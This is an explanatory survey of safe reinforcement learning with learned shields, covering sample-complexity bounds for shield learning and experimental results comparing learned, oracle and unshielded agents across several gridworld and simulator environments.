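With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, p_min = 0.01, a communication time of ten steps, and all unstated constants set to one, H is about 46, m is about 500 million, and the bound is about 3 · 10¹⁵ steps. In this example, 1/H² sets the accuracy. If p_min were 0.0001, p_min would set it instead, and m would rise to about 11.5 billion. Roderick and colleagues say they did not aim for a tight bound, and that the bound does not reflect the savings from exploring only where the reward requires it.

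The theorem bounds the number of suboptimal steps but not their timing, so the agent may act well for a long time and then explore again. It also doesn't guarantee that ASE will learn the full true shield, since ASE may never certify safe pairs that are not needed for reward.

### Equal sets and equal returns

An exact threshold shield needs a positive gap, whereas the bounds for budget shields need slack. An environment can have one without the other.

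With a 5% limit, jumping gives the corridor a gap of zero, so a pessimistic shield may never match the true one. But a 5% limit on the whole run has a slack of 0.05, so the return under a learned budget shield still approaches the best safe return. Even if the threshold shield never allows jumping, a robot that wants to reach the island loses nothing, because crossing is more likely to succeed.

For the opposite case, suppose the robot's only first move puts it on a low or a high ledge with equal probability, and the only way down has a 2% risk from the low ledge and an 8% risk from the high one. A threshold shield that looks one step ahead compares safety probabilities of 0.98 and 0.92 with 0.95. Both differ from the threshold by 0.03, so a moderate number of descents is enough to show which side each is on. But the total risk is exactly 5% whatever the robot does, so a 5% limit on the whole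 run leaves no slack. As long as the intervals have any width, the worst-case risk is above the limit and a budget shield cannot start.

Returns also depend less on rarely visited states. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of sample bounds, about H²/Δ² samples can be enough to identify the best policy, where H is the length of an episode and the best action's return exceeds that of every alternative by at least Δ in all states the agent can reach. This holds regardless of the number of states and actions. States that every policy rarely visits add little to the number of samples needed. Two shields, however, are equal only if they agree on every state-action pair, including one that the agent meets once in a million episodes.

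### Lower bounds

Lu and Yi also prove that their sample count is close to the best possible for finding one safe policy with a high return. Any learner that succeeds with probability at least two thirds on all problems of their type needs, up to a constant, at least

|S||A| · ( 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) )

samples in the worst case. Here ε is the permitted loss of return, and ρ is the margin by which the policies used for comparison stay below the permitted probability of a violation, so it is a form of slack. Their algorithm matches this bound up to logarithms if the number of next states per pair is bounded and it can solve the planning problem, which is NP-hard in general.

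The proof for the safety term uses a case where each of many states has one slightly safer action. The robot rarely fails whichever action it takes, so each sample gives little information about which action is safer, and the learner has to find the safer action in nearly all states. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum return of 100, learning the return to within 0.5 takes about as many samples as certifying safety with a margin of 0.005. Both terms are then 4 million samples per state-action pair, leaving out constants.

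These learners can sample any pair at will, so the bound doesn't include travel time, and they return a single policy rather than a whole shield. Akshay and colleagues give a lower bound for the even narrower task of checking that a fixed policy reaches its target with certainty. If p_min is unknown, no number of samples that depends only on the size of the model and the confidence is enough. Their method, which uses a known p_min, needs a number of samples exponential in D, and they leave open whether this is necessary.

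No lower bound published in 2025 or 2026 appears to cover an agent that learns the complete shield while acting under it, and no upper bound for that task combines the gap, the travel time and the rounds of growth. Brorholt and colleagues state that their estimates converge but give no rate. Heck and colleagues assume an exact model for their shields and name faster convergence to more permissive shields, using limited data, as future work.

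## What have experiments with learned shields shown?

No published theorem gives the time an agent needs to complete a shield while acting under it, so the evidence comes from experiments. In most of them, a learned shield reduces accidents during training. It is harder to judge whether the learned shield becomes equal to the true one, because researchers usually report rewards and violations, not which state-action pairs each shield allows.

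### Shields from learned automata

In 2022, two groups built shields for agents that started without any model. Waga and colleagues start with a separate node for every recorded history and merge nodes whose continuations match. If a car once hit a wall after turning left at one node, and that node is merged with another, the shield also blocks the left turn at the second node, even though the car has never tried it there. The shield treats other untried actions as safe, so it blocks an action only if a recorded run, directly or through a merge, ends in a violation.

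Experiments on seven simulated tasks, with 30 runs each, compared this shield with ordinary reinforcement learning and with safe padding, an earlier method that learns a model without merging. This shield had the fewest training episodes with violations on all seven tasks. In a car-racing task, it reduced the number of these episodes by about 77% compared with ordinary learning. In a small grid shared with a randomly moving robot, the average number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623.

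The effect on the final controllers varied. In a taxi task, the share of test episodes without a violation rose from 57% to 100%, and the reward also rose. In the grid with two robots, the share without a violation fell from 80% to 73%, and the mean reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues suspect that merging sometimes blocked useful actions because they resembled harmful ones.

This is also a problem for convergence. The merging algorithm is guaranteed to find a correct automaton once the data contain a certain set of runs, but the shield may prevent the agent from producing them. Waga and colleagues argue that the shield still becomes safe in the limit if the agent eventually explores all allowed actions and episodes are long enough. Their argument does not cover safe actions blocked by a mistaken merge, because the agent may never collect the data that would undo the merge.

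*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar loop for environments with random outcomes. The method infers a Markov decision process from the agent's runs, capturing only what matters for safety. It then computes a shield from this model and repeats the process as the agent collects more runs. In a case study on slippery gridworlds, the shields prevented more violations as the agent explored more. However, the learned model contains no unsafe outcomes until one appears in the data, so the shield has nothing to avoid before then.

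### How many mistakes are necessary?

For qualitative safety, the number of mistakes can be bounded even if neither the graph nor p_min is known. Suppose a learner can identify states exactly and runs the backward computation on the transitions observed so far. The agent may take any pair that remains. Each episode begins in a state the true shield allows, and the learner recomputes its shield after every episode.

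1. The observed next states are always among the true ones, so the learned shield allows every pair that the true shield allows. The starting state therefore always has an allowed action.
2. If an episode ends in an unsafe state, the agent must at some point have taken an allowed pair and landed in a state that the learned shield had removed. This transition was new, because the shield would otherwise have blocked the pair.
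3. After the episode, the learner blocks this pair. It never allows the pair again, since observed supports can only grow.

Every episode with a violation therefore uses up at least one pair that the true shield blocks, so there cannot be more such episodes than pairs. In the corridor, the robot falls at most twice, once by crossing and once by jumping. If the learner recomputes its shield only every 1,000 episodes, the same argument gives a bound of 2,000 falls, because the robot can repeat a mistake until the next update.

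The bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. A leak with a probability of one in 20 million may cause its single accident very late. The shield of Waga and colleagues has no such bound, because it identifies a situation by its history. The agent can make the same mistake after many different histories before the learner merges those histories.

With a risk limit, one accident is not enough to reject a pair. Suppose jumping has a 6% risk of a fall and the limit is 5%. Even if exactly 6% of the observed jumps end in a fall, it takes about 2,000 jumps, including about 120 falls, before a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval excludes 5%. The number of falls needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the risk and the limit.

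### A direct test with a known graph

Brorholt and colleagues tested the loop of acting, counting, re-estimating and recomputing on shields with a risk limit. The learner knew the graph but not the probabilities. They used five environments:

| Environment | States | Task and danger |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep away from a plane that changes altitude at random; the agent's own aircraft sometimes ignores instructions |
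| Antlion | 400 | Walk around a predator to a goal; slips towards the predator become likelier close to it |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach goals with different rewards without slipping into holes |
| Crossroads | 202 | Choose between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk at every step |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in; later checkpoints are riskier |

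The experiments used 21 settings to train agents, with each run repeated 100 times. By default, the shield was pessimistic, used linearly updating intervals, allowed a 5% risk over 100 steps, and changed every 1,000 episodes. One comparison agent had no shield, only a penalty for violations. Another used an oracle shield, which was computed by the same method from the true probabilities and is therefore the true shield, including its fallback for hopeless states.

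At first, the learned shield had hardly any certified pairs in most environments, so without the fallback the agent would have had no permitted action in many states. The fallback allows every action whose worst-case safety is within 0.01 of the best action's. In these states, all actions start with a worst-case safety close to 0, so the fallback allows them all and the most pessimistic shield initially blocks nothing.

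This freedom supplies the first data but also leaves much of the first 1,000 episodes nearly unshielded. A robot that can always stay at its base never gets this freedom.

After the first update, the worst-case values differed, and the shield suddenly became much more selective. The reward then dropped in the antlion, sinkholes and gravity environments. The agent had learned its policy when it could choose almost any action, and now had to adapt to a different set of actions. The reward recovered over time.

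In every environment except aircraft, certified actions replaced the fallback in most steps after one or two updates. The exception was shields based on Hoeffding intervals, which sometimes never became precise enough. In the aircraft environment, the fallback remained common because the other plane moves at random and its behaviour takes more data to learn.

### Results against the oracle

In most environments, agents with the learned shield caused about as many violations during training as agents with the oracle. Agents without a shield generally caused more, especially in crossroads and gravity, where the extra reward outweighed the penalty. The similar totals for the learned shield and the oracle do not show that the two blocked the same actions. Random moves bypass the learned shield, and if the oracle agent explored in the same way, some violations in both totals came from moves that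 neither shield checked.

The final policies in gravity differed more clearly. Without a shield, the agent earned 30.35 and violated safety in 99.2% of episodes. With the oracle, it earned 19.86 and violated safety in 4.5% of episodes. With the default learned shield, it earned 8.27 and violated safety in 3.9%. The learned shield was about as safe as the oracle, but its agent earned less than half the reward. The learned shield may have been too pessimistic, still blocking risky but acceptable pairs near the well, and the agent's own learning may also have been incomplete.

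In the aircraft environment, the agent with the learned shield earned slightly more reward than the agent with the oracle shield by taking slightly more risk. A pessimistic shield should not be riskier than the true one if its intervals contain the true probabilities and it uses only certified pairs. In this experiment, however, the learned shield mostly used the fallback, which compares actions with one another. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent visited profitable states more often, which narrowed the intervals for those states and made the states look safer than less explored ones.

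### How a pessimistic shield can settle on a mediocre route

The same mechanism can keep an agent on a mediocre early route. Suppose a state offers two routes. The left is safe with probability 0.90 and the right with probability 0.94, and an attempt that isn't safe ends in failure. Both routes exceed a 5% limit on failure, so the true shield uses its fallback and allows only the right route, because the left is more than 0.01 worse.

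Suppose the agent has taken the left route 200 times, with 20 failures, and the right route five times, with none. With linearly updating intervals that start at [0.0001, 0.9999], the worst-case safety is 0.857 on the left and 0.50 on the right. The learned shield therefore allows only the left route, while the true shield allows only the right. From then on, the agent takes the right route only through random moves. With two actions and an exploration rate of 5%, that happens in one visit out of 40.

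Brorholt and colleagues compared random exploration over all actions with random exploration over only the actions the shield allowed. With the restriction, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found an admissible route. In some environments this made no significant difference to the reward, because the first route was good enough. In the antlion and gravity environments, it kept the agent from finding more promising routes.

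This comparison is the clearest experimental sign that a learned shield can stop improving because it limits the data it learns from. The result agrees with the proof that a pessimistic shield may never come to allow more actions if the agent takes only certified ones. But the comparison measures the reward of the resulting policies, not how many safe state-action pairs remained blocked.

Random moves over all actions also leave large gaps. If every episode lasted 100 steps, 10,000 episodes would contain about 50,000 random moves. In gravity, that is an average of 25 per state, divided among the state's actions. Certifying a single action with a 5% limit under the Clopper–Pearson interval takes 72 visits without a failure, even if the shield checks only one step ahead. States far from the agent's usual route receive far fewer random moves than average.

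A map of the states visited in one antlion run of 10,000 episodes shows that the agent reached the goal along a few narrow paths under the two pessimistic interval shields. It moved more freely around its routes under the oracle or without a shield. With MAP estimates, it almost never left the area where it started.

The poor result for MAP estimates probably has to do with the fallback. Interval methods initially give all uncertain actions values near zero, so none looks much safer than the others and the fallback allows them all. MAP estimates start with equal probabilities for all possible next states, so an action that leads away from the predator already looks safer than one that leads past it. With a margin of only 0.01, the fallback may then block every action that would take the ant towards the goal.

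Optimistic shields allow almost everything until there is evidence of danger, so agents using them explored more widely. Brorholt and colleagues found that pessimistic shields did not always lead to safer final policies. They give the example of the aircraft environment, where an optimistic learner could discover a safer alternative that a pessimistic shield had ruled out for lack of data. The choice of estimator mattered most in the sinkholes and gravity environments, where the goals or checkpoints are far apart and finding a good route depends heavily on exploration.

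### Update frequency

More frequent updates base the shield on fresher data but also restrict the agent earlier. The table gives the final reward and the probability of a violation for different intervals between updates. In crossroads, the reward was 5.12 and the probability of a violation was 0.0% for every interval.

| Environment | Every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
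|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.99; 10.5% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.81; 7.8% | 14.72; 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74; 9.7% | −10.46; 11.0% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.17; 3.7% | 6.06; 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71; 5.4% | 84.78; 4.1% | 57.05; 3.6% | 54.40; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32; 0.0% | 2.95; 1.9% | 8.27; 3.9% | 11.02; 3.5% | 12.92; 8.2% |

In antlion and gravity, longer update intervals clearly increased the reward, probably because the agent spends more episodes under the permissive initial fallback and has seen more of the environment when it gets its first selective shield. But in sinkholes, updating every 500 episodes gave the highest reward. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single interval is best everywhere.

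These differences are evidence that the learned shields did not all fully converge within the training time. If they had all matched the true shield early enough for the agents to adapt, the interval between updates should hardly have affected the final results. The change from 5.27 to −10.74 in antlion means that the shields, the policies trained under them, or both still depended on the order in which the agent gathered its data.

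### Similar results from different shields

A longer horizon makes the shield account for more distant dangers, and in gravity it had a strong effect:

| Shield in gravity | Reward | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Learned, 6 steps | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Learned, 25 steps | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| Learned, 50 steps | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Learned, 75 steps | 13.55 | 6.9% |
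| Learned, 100 steps | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Learned, 150 steps | 3.81 | 2.5% |
| Learned, 200 steps | 1.24 | 1.5% |
| Oracle, 100 steps | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The paper gives the violation rate for the default setting as 3.9% in one table and 4.0% in another. The horizon had much less influence in antlion and sinkholes. Aircraft episodes last only 20 steps, so a longer horizon has no effect on them.

Part of the decline in gravity comes from real danger that a short horizon misses. Estimation errors may also contribute, since they add up over the horizon and make a pessimistic shield stricter. Brorholt and colleagues report the oracle for only one horizon, which is not enough to separate the two causes.

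The table also shows why reward and violation rates cannot establish that two shields are equal. With a 50-step horizon, the learned shield led to almost the same reward as the oracle but three times as many violations. With a 100-step horizon, it almost matched the oracle's violation rate but led to far less reward. Even matching on both measures would not be enough, since in crossroads, learned shields with short horizons led to the same reward and violation rate as no shield.

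Reward and violation rate depend only on the pairs that the policy uses. Suppose the robot in the corridor earns the same reward at its base as on the island. It has no reason to cross or jump, so its final policy never does either. Both measures are therefore the same whether the learned shield allows crossing, wrongly allows an 8% risk, or blocks everything except staying at the base. Random moves during training might reveal some of these differences, but only in states that the robot visits.

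Brorholt and colleagues also measured the model's error directly, by averaging the total-variation error over all state-action pairs. Most of the improvement came with the first update. Later data mainly improved the estimates for pairs that the agent already visited often, which had little effect on the average. An exact shield requires small errors on every pair that could change a decision, and the average can be small even when one of these errors is large. In a model with 1,000 pairs, an error of 0.5 on one pair adds only 0.0005 to the average.

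A learned shield can also be exact despite a large average error, if the poorly estimated pairs are far from the threshold or do not affect safety. Counting the pairs on which the learned shield and the oracle disagree would show whether the learned shield is exact. Brorholt and colleagues computed both shields but did not report this count.

### When a simulator supplies the visits

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues separated the statistical question from the problem of exploration by sampling every state-action pair in a simulator, between 10 and 20,000 times, before the agent began to learn. They then computed a budget shield and trained a policy under it. They tested this on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with coloured bombs, and Pacman, with three random seeds per setting.

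They compared four versions of the shield:

| Information given to the shield | Result |
|---|---|
| True transition probabilities | Reference for reward and safety |
| Observed frequencies, treated as exact | Often a high reward, but frequent failures to meet the safety requirement with small and moderate samples |
| Intervals and the true graph | Met the requirement; reward rose with more samples |
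| Intervals and p_min, but no graph | Met the requirement; needed extra samples to establish the graph |

The version based on observed frequencies fails because it can underestimate risk when it has few samples. If an action has a 5% risk of an accident, ten samples contain no accident with a probability of about 60%. The estimated risk is then zero, and the shield treats the action as safe. After 20,000 samples, the typical error is only about 0.15 percentage points, so this version becomes much more reliable, though it still has no safety guarantee.

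The interval shields, by contrast, sometimes could not start with too few samples, as in the slippery version of Pacman, because even the safest policy had a worst-case risk above the limit. More samples narrowed the intervals until the shield could start, and the reward then increased towards that of the known model.

Without the graph, the learner also has to show that it has not missed a next state. It adds up the lower ends of the intervals for all observed next states and accepts the list of next states as complete once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min. The number of samples this takes depends strongly on the state-action pair. In a model with four states and three actions, p_min = 0.01 and an overall confidence of 95%, a pair that always leads to the same state passes after 753 samples. A pair that leads to each of two states half the time needs about 108,000, because both intervals have to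 be extremely narrow. A test based on how long a next state of probability 0.01 could have stayed unseen would require far fewer samples.

With large samples, the interval shields came close to the reward obtained with the known model, which is the kind of convergence the theory predicts for budget shields. The experiments give weaker evidence of safety because each evaluation used 15 episodes, and even 15 episodes without a safety violation are compatible with a risk of up to 22% at 95% confidence. The assurance that the risk stays within the limit therefore comes mainly from the theorem.

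The simulator could run dangerous pairs without consequences, so the agent never needed its own shield to permit them. The experiment supports the claim that enough samples make the shield nearly as good as one from the true model, but it does not test whether an agent could have collected those samples safely.
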